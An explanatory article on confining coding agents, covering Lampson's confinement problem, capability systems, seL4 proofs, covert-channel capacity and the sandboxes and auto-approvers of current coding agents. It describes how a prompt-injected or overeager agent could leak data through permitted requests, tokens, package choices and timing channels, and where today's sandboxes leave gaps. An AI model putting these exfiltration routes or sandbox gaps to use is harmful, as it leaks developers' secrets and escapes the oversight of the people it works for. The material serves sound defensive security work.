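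**Transitivity.** If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must also run confined. A trusted program is one that the customer believes will neither leak the data nor help a confined caller leak it. The shell, the test runner and the project's libraries should all run inside the agent's sandbox during the repair. The build server described earlier breaks this rule by running the agent's test file with a network connection and a release key. An editable test tool that runs outside the sandbox also breaks it.

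The model is also a program that the harness calls. If it runs on a provider's servers, the developer has to trust the provider with any source code that enters a prompt. The developer can instead run the model inside the confined environment, but this requires suitable hardware and a model whose weights are available.

The supervisor can't run confined, so it has to be trustworthy. Its designers must list every channel it offers and block each one. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his seven examples were meant to cover only the range of possibilities he had thought of.

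**Masking.** The caller must determine everything the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. This includes the bill, which a fixed price per repair would mask. The service can refuse the job, and Lampson compared the arrangement to an ordinary purchase order. For a coding agent, package downloads are a more pressing case, because the agent's choice of which packages to request from a public registry can carry information. The developer can mask this channel by fixing the list of packages and versions in advance and having a separate program fetch them before the agent sees any private code.

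**Enforcement.** The supervisor must make the program's use of covert channels match what the caller specified. This might require slowing the program down or adding dummy disk accesses. The supervisor could give an agent a fixed share of the processor and release its result at a fixed time, however early the agent finished. That seems excessive for a task as small as fixing one test. As a less demanding alternative, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

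Later operating systems enforce parts of these rules. SELinux, an extension added to the Linux kernel source in 2003, lets an administrator permit a program to read a sensitive file while denying it network access. Crowell and colleagues compare this to masking for storage and legitimate channels, but point out that it does not address covert channels and that writing a reliable policy takes an expert. HiStar, a research system, labels files, threads and memory and checks every flow between them. This removes many storage channels that SELinux leaves open, but timing channels remain, and developers may have to rewrite existing software to run on HiStar.

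### Boebert's objection to capabilities

For years, researchers doubted that a capability system could enforce confinement. Much of the doubt came from a 1984 paper in which Earl Boebert argued that an "unmodified capability machine" could not enforce multilevel security. Under multilevel security, every program has a clearance and every resource has a classification. The Simple Security Property lets a program read only at or below its own level, and the \*-Property lets it write only at or above that level, so information cannot move to a lower level.

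Miller and colleagues reconstruct the argument with a low-level program, Alice, and a high-level program, Bob. There is one memory segment at each level, Low and High. Alice may read and write Low and may write to High. Bob may read and write High and may read Low. All of this obeys both properties, but the system then fails in three moves:

1. Alice copies her capability for writing to Low into the Low segment itself.
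2. Bob, who may read Low, takes the capability out.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the new capability to write it into Low.

Boebert's conclusion is correct for the machine described, which lets a program send a capability wherever it can send data. In most capability systems, however, the kernel or language runtime keeps capabilities separate from data, and reading one is a different operation from reading the other. The system can therefore let Bob read data from Low without letting him read capabilities from it. If no right to read or write capabilities crosses between levels, the attack fails at the second move.

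Miller and Shapiro give another answer, in which a small trusted program connects the levels. In their "data diode", the low-level program holds a writing end that accepts only integers, and the high-level program holds a reading end that returns only the last integer written. A diagram of references would suggest that a capability could pass through the diode, and one has to read the diode's code to see that it can't. The customer therefore has to trust that code, though it is only a few lines long.

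The objection persisted longer than it should have. In 1988 Paul Karger wrote that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but a few pages later he explained how one of them, KeyKOS, solved it. In 2003 Boebert called his own 1984 paper "no more than an offhand remark".

The objection still applies to password capabilities and web access tokens, because any channel that carries text to an agent can also carry a token. Suppose an agent may read a public issue tracker and a private repository. If an issue contains a token for posting to the tracker, the agent can use it to copy private data to the public tracker, unless its sandbox blocks the connection.

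### The KeyKOS factory

KeyKOS, a capability operating system in commercial use from 1983, confined programs with a mechanism called a factory. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS* (1986), describe two owners who distrust each other. One has a secret algorithm and wants people to use it without copying it. The other has private data and wants to run the algorithm without showing the data to its owner. They proceed as follows:

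1. The algorithm's owner, called the builder, installs the program in a factory along with the capabilities it needs, and seals the factory. According to Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, a patent on the mechanism, the builder then keeps only a key for requesting new copies of the program.
2. The customer receives such a key and, before handing over any data, asks a factory of their own to inspect the builder's.
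3. If the inspection succeeds, the customer supplies storage, and the builder's factory creates a new copy of the program in it.
4. The customer receives a capability to the copy and gives it the data.

The inspection checks the program's capabilities, not its code. It accepts "sensory" capabilities, which allow only reading and, like a membrane, impose the same limit on anything the program obtains through them. In KeyKOS, any other capability that leads out of the new program is called a hole. For example, a factory might contain a capability to the builder's space bank, the program that allocates storage. The new program could then save the customer's data in the builder's storage, so the inspection would reject that capability. A customer can still accept particular holes if they trust the programs those holes lead to.

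The customer learns whether the factory has any holes outside the accepted set, but doesn't see the algorithm or learn whether it gives correct answers.

Factories don't need Lampson's memoryless rule because each customer gets a separate copy of the program, and the builder has no capability to call that copy. The copy may therefore keep data between calls. By the same reasoning, an agent's notes could be acceptable if they belong to one project and every session that reads them is confined at least as tightly as the session that wrote them.

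Suppose a vendor distributed its harness through a factory. The developer would give the harness its references to the repository after the inspection, so these would not count as holes, but a built-in connection to the vendor's model would. The developer would learn from the inspection that the harness had this connection and whether it had any others, such as one to a reporting service, but not whether the connection to the model was safe.

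The scheme depends on KeyKOS itself working correctly. Rajunas and colleagues put the security-critical code at 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 lines outside it, including the official space bank and the program that creates factories. They concede that timing channels remain, because a program can sometimes tell from how long it takes to access a shared page of memory whether another program has recently used it.

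### The EROS constructor and the meaning of "confined"

EROS was a redesign of KeyKOS, and its constructor does the same job as the KeyKOS factory. Its "weak" capabilities, described in lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002), serve the same purpose as sensory ones. *Confinement (even with TPMs) and DRM are not mutually exclusive* (Shapiro, 2006) mentions that the constructor also checks that storage comes from an authentic space bank. A false bank could keep its own access to the storage it gives out, and inspecting the program's capabilities would not reveal this.

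In an earlier message, *confinement with endogenous verification*, Shapiro (2005) describes the constructor's check as static. It examines the capabilities a program will start with and doesn't need to observe the program as it runs. Shapiro accepts that the system may contain bugs, but argues that EROS at least has a definition of correct behaviour against which it can be judged.

In Miller and Shapiro's simplified factory, whose stored state contains only code, such a check certifies that a new program starts with no connections to the outside except those the customer gives it. They exclude covert channels from this claim, as well as any service that was already running, because the customer can't know what connections that service has. They compare the two cases to calculators. A buyer can see that no wires come out of a pocket calculator, but can't make the same check on a calculator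 that the manufacturer offers through a website. A coding agent that runs on its vendor's servers resembles the website calculator, so the developer has to rely on the vendor's word about its connections.

### The EROS proof

In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that a single check before a program starts is enough to confine it, even if the program runs for months and creates other programs. They built a mathematical model of a class of capability systems that includes EROS, with rules for what programs can do and how capabilities can move. In this model, if a program passes the initial check, no sequence of permitted operations lets it write to anything outside its confinement that the customer has not authorised. Miller and colleagues cite the proof as the formal answer to Boebert, because it covers any capability system that controls the transfer of data separately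 from the transfer of capabilities.

The result assumes that the real kernel behaves like the model and that the constructor and space bank work correctly. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) notes that the EROS model was simpler than its own model of the seL4 kernel and had no formal connection to EROS's code. A programming mistake in EROS could therefore break confinement without contradicting the theorem.

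### From a model to the kernel's code

The seL4 project closed much of that gap. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) first proved that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification. Let *A* be the specification and *C* the code, and let execution(*X*, *s*, *a*) be the set of states that *X* can reach from state *s* through a sequence of steps *a*. The proof shows that, for every *s* and *a*,

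execution(*C*, *s*, *a*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *a*).

The code never does anything that the specification rules out. Proving this took about 25 person-years, but it allowed later researchers to prove security properties of the much simpler specification and apply them to the code.

Sewell and colleagues used it to prove two such properties. Both refer to a policy, a graph that groups the system's programs and resources under labels and shows which rights each label has over the others. Integrity means a program can change only what the policy lets it change. "Authority confinement" means if the capabilities in the system fit the policy before a kernel call, they still fit it afterwards. This second property limits something closer to permission than to authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

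The theorems apply only to policies in which the running program does not have complete control over a program with another label, and any two programs that can send each other capabilities share a label. The same caution led to treating the agent and its editable test tool as one object. The proof took about 10 person-months and 10,500 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The group had earlier tried and failed twice to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant model, because a single kernel call can combine several take-grant steps whose conditions don't all hold along the way.

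The worked example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must not let information pass between them. The router inside it is an untrusted, full copy of Linux. At every switch, a small manager program deletes the router and starts a fresh one that can reach only the newly chosen network. The theorems limit what the router can change, but they do not cover the manager, which has access to both networks, so engineers have to verify its code separately. A launcher that starts a fresh agent for each repository would be in a similar position and need similar scrutiny.

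Integrity limits writing but doesn't protect secrets. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof about information flow, which is closer to what Lampson wanted. They divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs, memory and kernel objects, and specify which partitions may send information to which others. They assume that the attacker controls every program that runs after start-up and knows everything, including all the code and the configuration, except the contents of the other partitions.

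The theorem compares two possible states of the system, *s* and *t*. For a partition *p*, sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) is the set of partitions that may influence *p* during the next *n* steps. In outline:

if *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler and on sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then after *n* steps they still agree on *p*.

If the developer's credentials are in a partition with no permitted route to the agent's partition, changing them does not affect anything the agent can observe through the channels the proof covers, whatever code the agent runs. The proof applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. A partition can contain an entire Linux system with ordinary development tools.

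Murray and colleagues spent about 51 person-months on this over 21 months, nearly half of it removing open choices from the specification. If a specification permits two visible results, code that chooses between them based on a secret can still meet the specification. The work also uncovered channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability might be able to detect whether another partition still held one. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place no partition can reach.

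The proof's conditions exclude a good deal that an ordinary development machine relies on:

- **Devices.** No device may write directly to memory, and only the timer may interrupt the processor. Drivers have to keep asking their devices for news.
- **Changing connections.** The channels between partitions must stay fixed, because destroying one sends a signal to both sides. Partitions also can't pass capabilities to each other. A launcher that withdraws an agent's access halfway through a session, by destroying a channel between partitions, would therefore fall outside the theorem.
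- **Unproved parts.** The theorem assumes a correct compiler, correct hardware, correct start-up code and 450 correct lines of assembly. It also assumes a single processor.
- **Timing.** The model has no detailed account of time. Partitions that share a processor cache can still affect each other's speed, and a partition can overrun its turn by making a kernel call just before the turn ends. Murray and colleagues name remedies, such as clearing the cache at every switch, but leave the choice to whoever deploys the system because each one costs performance.

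## Covert channels and how far they can be limited

The seL4 proofs do not cover timing. Lampson proposed limiting a covert channel's rate as an easier alternative to closing it. To judge whether a slow leak is acceptable, someone has to find the channel, measure its rate and compare that with the size of the secret.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Lampson used "covert" for only one of his three classes, the channels that nobody meant to carry information. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* in the US Defense Department's 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria defines a covert channel more broadly, as any channel through which a process can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. There are two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one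 process varies its use of system resources, and another detects the change in its own response times.

Lampson's storage channels therefore became covert channels too. His legitimate channels, such as the bill, now usually count as information hiding, where two parties may communicate but only about certain subjects. Millen (1999) describes this change in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* and doubts that anyone can reliably tell storage channels from timing channels. The standard puzzle is the disk-arm channel, because the position of a disk's arm is stored state, but another program learns about it only from how the disk handles that program's own requests. Researchers have called it a timing channel with a storage element, but it could equally be called a storage channel with a timing element.

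The classification matters when a proof covers only one type of channel. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) points out that seL4's information-flow proof rules out storage channels only through state the kernel touches. A processor cache also stores data, but the kernel largely does not track its contents. Checking whether a proof's model includes the state in question is therefore safer than checking whether the channel counts as "storage".

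Ge and colleagues distinguish covert channels, in the narrow sense, from side channels. The sender in a covert channel cooperates with the receiver, while the sender in a side channel is a victim that leaks information through its normal operation. An agent controlled by a prompt injection is a cooperating sender, which is worse because it can use the channel at full speed.

### Finding a channel

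Millen first encountered covert channels while working on a security kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which formalises the two multilevel security rules in Boebert's argument, when the kernel's designer explained that a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The access rules did not cover this channel because they governed reading and writing files, and the remaining quota is not a file.

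Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, is a systematic way to look for such gaps. An analyst lists the attributes that programs share and the operations available to them, and marks each operation that reads (R) or modifies (M) an attribute. Suppose the agent with the failing test shares a disk with another user's program, and a nightly backup copies the disk to a different machine:

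| Shared attribute | Write a file | Ask for free space | Run the backup | List backup sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the agent's files | M | | R | |
| Free disk space | R, M | R | | |
| Size of the last backup | | | M | R |

A row is suspicious if the agent can use an operation marked M and the other program can use one marked R. The other program can't read the agent's files, but it can ask for free space, so the second row is a possible storage channel. The analyst next adds indirect entries. For example, the backup reads the files and its size depends on them, so anyone who lists backup sizes learns something about the files. This puts an R in the last cell of the top row, which makes that row another candidate. Finally, the analyst checks by hand whether the two programs could coordinate well enough to use each candidate. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs some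 way to measure time.

Millen reports that people preferred this method to tools that analysed formal specifications, partly because they needed only a summary of a system's commands to apply it. Its weakness is that the analyst has to list the attributes, and the matrix will have no row for any the analyst doesn't think of, such as the processor cache.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's theory of noninterference (1982) instead defines what it would mean for no channel to exist. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, summarises it as follows: one security domain does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. In a simplified notation, let *w* be a sequence of commands from every program on the system, and let purge_A(*w*) be the same sequence with program A's commands removed. Let out_B(*w*) be everything program B observes when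 the system runs *w*. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every *w*,

out_B(*w*) = out_B(purge_A(*w*)).

Let A be the agent and B the other program on the disk. If A writes a large file and B then checks how much space is free, B gets a different result than it would have without the write, so the equation fails. Giving each program a fixed allotment of disk space would make the equation hold for this pair of commands.

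The definition covers only what the model includes in out_B. If the model records B's answers but not how long they took, a system can satisfy the equation and still have timing channels. Millen also notes that noninterference applies to abstract machines, so researchers needed further theorems to connect it to real systems. These theorems required a good description of what each user can see, and a poor one produced warnings about channels that didn't exist. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* adds that security properties, unlike ordinary safety properties, tend not to survive when developers refine a design step by step. Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they had to remove open choices from seL4's specification.

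### Measuring a channel

If nobody can remove a channel, the next step is to estimate its capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass through it reliably. For one use of the channel, let *X* be what the sender does and *Y* what the receiver observes. Their mutual information, in bits, is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The mutual information *I* between the sender's action and the receiver's observation is zero when the two are independent, and 1 bit when the sender acts on a fair coin toss and the observation always reveals the result. Capacity per use is the largest value of *I* over all the ways the sender could choose its actions. Multiplying capacity by the number of uses per second gives a rate. Noise reduces the rate but doesn't close the channel. Lampson observed that, with suitable coding, a program can send information reliably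 through any nonzero effect on the system, however small.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's capacity is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and the guideline reasons that a system shouldn't count as secure if it leaks as fast as a common device prints.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most environments, because removing it could be very expensive.
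- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the trusted computing base should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible.

Millen stresses that these figures were guidelines and never requirements. By 1999, the terminals on which the first threshold was based had almost disappeared, and Millen knew of nearly unavoidable hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second.

### What a rate limit protects

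A 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes at 1 bit per second. Leaking a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 2,500 years, even at 100 bits per second.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 10 megabytes of source code | 1 terabyte of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 25 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 2.5 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years |

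Rate limits therefore protect large secrets but not small ones. A channel that the 1985 guideline accepts in most environments could leak two keys during a ten-minute repair, while a channel it calls "high" would leak only a small fraction of a large dataset.

Changing keys often makes a rate limit more useful. If the developer replaces a 256-bit key every half hour, a covert channel limited to 0.1 bits per second can leak at most 180 bits of it before it expires. Keeping the key out of the sandbox would be better still.

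Comparing the rate with the size of a file can also be misleading. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting the number of leaked bits does not limit harm if the sender can choose which bits to leak. A medical record may contain thousands of bits, but the damaging part may be whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. Two programs that are "strategic", meaning they can reason about what is worth leaking, may already share enough background knowledge to settle on that fact as the one to leak, so the channel only has to carry a yes or no.

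On this account, a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds. The sender may not be strategic, the parties may lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity may be lower than the fact's entropy. Entropy is the average information in an answer. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

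which is never more than 1 bit. Meeting the capacity condition for such a fact would mean leaking less than one bit in the whole session.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and it probably overstates the contrast with ordinary programs. Lampson wanted to confine any program, including one whose author had already decided which fact to leak. An agent, however, can decide what to leak after it has read the data. In a prompt injection, the attacker can also state what they want to know, so the attacker and the agent need hardly any shared background knowledge.

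### Removing sharing and hiding time

Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, has a first-hand account of how a colleague of the writer demonstrated a timing channel on Multics. The writer realized that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. A program that has to wait because of what another program does can observe the wait. The most reliable defence is therefore to share nothing, for instance by giving the agent its own machine for the length of the repair, although that machine sits idle whenever the agent is waiting for its model.

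Fixed time slices let programs share a processor without revealing how much they use it. The scheduler allocates each program's turns in advance and doesn't give unused time to other programs. One program's demand therefore has no effect on another's turns, but the processor sits idle when a program doesn't need its full turn.

Other measures only slow a channel down. Millen mentions "fuzzy time", which adds small random errors to the system clock, and a setting that delays every system call by a chosen number of milliseconds. A large enough delay can reduce the leak rate as far as the administrator likes, but it also slows every legitimate program.

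Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, linked covert channels to how the confined program and its author observe time. This suggests giving each program a virtual time that advances only with the program's own work. The program then can't measure how long it waited for the processor, so it can't detect another program's load. Lipner thought that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

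Virtual time works only if programs have no other clock. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny attackers real time except in extremely constrained settings. They cite StopWatch, an effective but very slow system that runs three copies of a program and releases each visible event at the median of the copies' times. Virtual time would suit a coding agent poorly, because each reply from a remote model or package server roughly reveals the real time.

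### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues took a different approach, which they call time protection. It lets programs keep a real clock but tries to prevent them from using it to learn anything about other domains, which are groups of programs that the system should isolate from the rest. The main difficulty is the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. When one program fills a cache, it pushes out another program's data, and the other program then runs measurably slower.

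The kernel can divide a large cache between domains by controlling which pages of memory each domain receives. The number of separate portions, or "colours", is

*S* / (*w* × *P*),

where *S* is the cache's size, *w* is the number of places in it that can hold any given piece of data, and *P* is the size of a memory page. With 4-kilobyte pages, the second-level cache on the group's Intel machine has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The 32-kilobyte first-level cache has only 32 / (8 × 4) = 1, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it instead. On each switch between domains, the modified kernel does the following:

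1. It blocks the old domain's interrupts and switches to the new domain's own copy of the kernel.
2. It flushes the first-level caches and the other hidden state in the processor core.
3. It loads the small amount of kernel data that the domains still share, so that later access times don't depend on the old domain.
4. It waits until a fixed time has passed, because the length of the flush could itself reveal what the old domain did.

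Without separate kernels, the group measured a channel of 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second. Time protection cut this to 0.0006 bits per round. The group treats anything below 0.001 bits as closed or negligible, though the estimate was above the 0.0001 bits that sampling noise could explain. At 500 rounds per second, 0.0006 bits per round would be 0.3 bits per second, well below the old threshold of 1 bit per second. But if a receiver could extract all of it, a 256-bit key would leak in about 14 minutes, so the channel may not be negligible for keys.

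One larger channel remained on the Intel machine, leaking about 0.05 bits per use through the second-level cache. The group attributes it to the prefetcher, which loads data the processor is likely to need, because turning the prefetcher off removed most of the leak.

The measured costs were modest:

| | Intel x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from an idle domain, no protection | 0.18 µs | 0.7 µs |
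| Same switch with time protection | 30 µs | 27 µs |
| Same switch with every cache flushed | 271 µs | 414 µs |
| Slowdown from dividing the cache | Under 2% for most benchmarks | Under 1% for most, 6.5% at worst |

Domains usually switch every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so 30 microseconds adds well under 1%. These figures leave out a larger overhead. To confine a program that is trying to leak, the system must run only one domain at a time across all its processor cores, because programs on different cores can signal through the memory bus. The group thought current hardware probably could not prevent that. On a server with many cores, the agent and the other users would have to take turns using the entire machine.

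Better hardware would help. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, added support for clearing a processor's hidden state to an advanced RISC-V core and reported full protection against timing channels with a 1.0% loss of performance. Proving that time protection works has taken longer. Heiser (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, formalised time protection so that researchers could connect it to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. According to Sison's September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), the original plan was to record every memory address the kernel touches. This changed a part of the model that many existing proofs assumed was constant, and more than 685 breakages remained even after the team had repaired others. The team has since changed its approach and is still working on the proof. Sison (2026) wrote in July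 that the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so processor makers have to guarantee behaviour they now leave undocumented.

### Which channels matter for an agent

Most of an agent's opportunities to leak need none of this machinery. The table sorts them by Lampson's classes:

| What the agent can influence | Lampson's class | What limits the leak |
|---|---|---|
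| Requests to permitted services | Legitimate | Fixing the requests in advance, or blocking the network |
| The code it returns | Legitimate | Review before the developer publishes it |
| Files in a shared package cache | Storage | A separate cache for each project |
| Load on the processor, memory and disk | Covert | A separate machine, or fixed time slices |
| The state of a shared processor cache | Covert | Time protection |

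Permitted requests are by far the widest channel on most set-ups. A single one-kilobyte request can carry 8,000 bits, which would take about 20 seconds to send through the 395-bit-per-second channel in seL4. Ge and colleagues argue that covert channels from rented cloud machines are impossible to prevent because the machines can communicate with the outside world, so they aimed only to stop side channels there. Blocking the covert channel through the processor cache does little for a developer whose agent can still contact a website. It becomes worthwhile when the agent has no network access and handles small, valuable secrets on a shared machine.

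This partly justifies the narrow threat models in recent work on agent security. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) excludes side channels, covert channels and data hidden in permitted traffic. Both attacks that got past its system in testing hid data in permitted traffic. *Sandlock* (2026) excludes side channels, Santos-Grueiro excludes covert channels, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists channels such as timing and termination as a non-goal. These choices are reasonable for an agent that needs the network anyway, but none of the four designs can support a claim that a program is confined in Lampson's sense.

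Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, run the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines that the hardware protects from each other and from the host. The agent's files and network traffic go through the supervisor's machine instead of the host, which leaves fewer ways to signal to the host. Network throughput fell by half or more in their prototype, while file operations and short messages lost less than 15%. They don't claim to remove every covert channel. An agent that colludes with the host could still signal through simulated devices, performance counters or competition for shared hardware.

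Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address covert channels in *AgenticOS*, a design proposal from Tencent. Their kernel would allocate processor time in fixed slices, and a gateway would pad outgoing messages to standard sizes and control when they leave. They present these measures as ways to slow leaks rather than eliminate them.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) is the most direct attempt at measurement. Metere, who works for Enclawed, built a monitor that checks everything an agent sends and rewrites messages to remove places where data could hide. The monitor also gives each destination a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a set rate. Once the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere tested it against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound, and estimated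 the mutual information between what went in and what a receiver recovered. The estimate was zero for every channel except one involving images, which the monitor could limit but not close without ruining the pictures.

Capacity is the maximum over every possible method, including ones nobody has tried, so a result of zero against fifteen known methods doesn't establish that the capacity is zero. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

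## Operating-system sandboxes in current coding agents

Coding agents mostly run on macOS, Linux and Windows, so their makers build sandboxes from what those systems offer. On macOS they use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that applies a profile of rules to a process. On Linux they usually combine a seccomp filter with bubblewrap, a tool that starts a process with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Unlike Capsicum's capability mode, these mechanisms work with most development tools without changes to the tools' code.

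### One test command in a local sandbox

Suppose the developer has switched on the sandbox in Claude Code on a Linux machine, and the model proposes the command that runs the failing test. According to Anthropic's documentation, the following happens:

1. The harness compares the text of the command with the developer's rules. In "auto-allow" mode, most commands that will run in the sandbox need no further approval.
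2. The harness builds a profile from the settings of the developer, the project and the company. By default, the profile allows reading nearly the whole computer and writing to the repository and a temporary folder. Its list of permitted network destinations is empty.
3. Bubblewrap starts the command in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the real network. The only route out is a proxy that the harness runs outside the sandbox. Any process the command starts has the same limits.
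4. The kernel checks each operation as it happens. The test runner can read the date parser and save its results in the repository. If a test tries to write to the home directory, the kernel refuses and the test fails.
5. The harness passes the error to the model, which may propose the command again with a parameter that asks to run it outside the sandbox.

Depending on the settings, the developer may approve the retry or, in "auto mode", a second model may judge whether the command is safe. An existing rule can also approve it. If the developer has already allowed every command that starts with the test runner's name, that rule covers the retry too, and the tests run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The developer probably wrote the rule to avoid interruptions, not to give the tests access to their whole account. A "strict" setting turns off these retries.

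Retrying outside the sandbox also lets the test do anything the developer can, when it only needs to write to one folder. The developer could instead add that folder to the profile's write list, which keeps the command sandboxed but takes more effort than approving a prompt. Network exceptions are narrower because when a test tries to contact a new host, the command stays in the sandbox and waits for a decision about that host.

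OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and asks for approval before a command writes outside the workspace or uses the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The two products differ more when they can't enforce a sandbox. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though a setting can make it exit instead. With its newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, Codex refuses to run a command when the platform can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Refusing is the better default for an unattended agent.

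### Defaults in five products

The table compares the default settings in the companies' documentation, from mid-2026 for Codex and from October and November for Claude Code and Cursor. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Gemini CLI are off by default, so the table shows the limits that apply once the developer turns them on.

| Product | Sandbox on by default | Reads | Writes | Network | Who can grant exceptions | Where the agent loop runs |
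|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Nearly the whole computer | Working folder, temporary folder | No destinations until someone approves them | Developer, or a classifier in auto mode | Outside the sandbox |
| Codex, local | Yes | Nearly the whole computer | Workspace, temporary folders | Off | Developer, or a reviewing agent | Outside the sandbox |
| Cursor, local | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Nearly the whole computer | Workspace, temporary folders | A built-in list of package and developer sites | Classifier or developer | Outside the sandbox |
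| Gemini CLI | No | Unrestricted in the default macOS profile | Restricted | Allowed | Developer, by choosing a looser profile | Inside the container, with the Docker option |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Yes | One repository | A temporary environment and a branch | GitHub and a list of package sites | Repository and organisation administrators | Inside the temporary environment |

Cursor's row describes Auto-review, which Cursor's *Run Modes* lists as the recommended default since May 2026. Its "Run Everything" mode has no sandbox.

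Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) names Antigravity CLI as its successor. Companies and holders of paid keys can still use Gemini CLI. According to a version of Google's documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, Antigravity's sandbox was off by default and available only on macOS. DeepakNess tried the sandbox but turned it off because of repeated prompts to run an administrator command to fix file ownership. If a sandbox is unreliable, users may turn it off and lose its protection, however strict its rules are.

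GitHub's agent avoids the problem of broad reads by running on a separate machine, where the developer's home directory isn't present. It works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* states that the agent can access only the repository it is working in. But the environment must be able to install everything the tests need, which may be difficult if they depend on a database on the developer's own network.

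Even when a sandbox is on, it may not cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run with the developer's full access. A sandbox rule against reading a credentials file stops shell commands from reading it, but the agent's Read tool still can unless a second rule forbids it. GitHub similarly warns that its firewall covers processes the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment. These sandboxes therefore fail Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must always be invoked.

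Claude Code users can close most of this gap by isolating the entire Claude Code process. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, and recommends a container, a virtual machine or a separate tool that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the whole process.

### Approval fatigue and automatic approvers

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write, run a shell command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to the prompts, the approval fatigue described earlier. It then added the operating-system sandbox, which cut prompts by 84%.

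The 84% figure measures permission prompts, not harm. The sandbox improves security only if its limits are tight enough to make the eliminated prompts unnecessary, and perhaps also if users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

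In a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, Rashidi's survey found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions.

Several companies now let another model handle the approvals. Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for. If four overeager actions come up during a long session and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

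1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53.

Anthropic accordingly presents auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox and not as a substitute for one.

Codex has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The main agent stays in its sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to cross the boundary. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Claude Code's users approve 93% of prompts, but the two rates are hard to compare because those users were also approving routine commands. An approval rate also doesn't measure whether the reviewer rejected the right requests.

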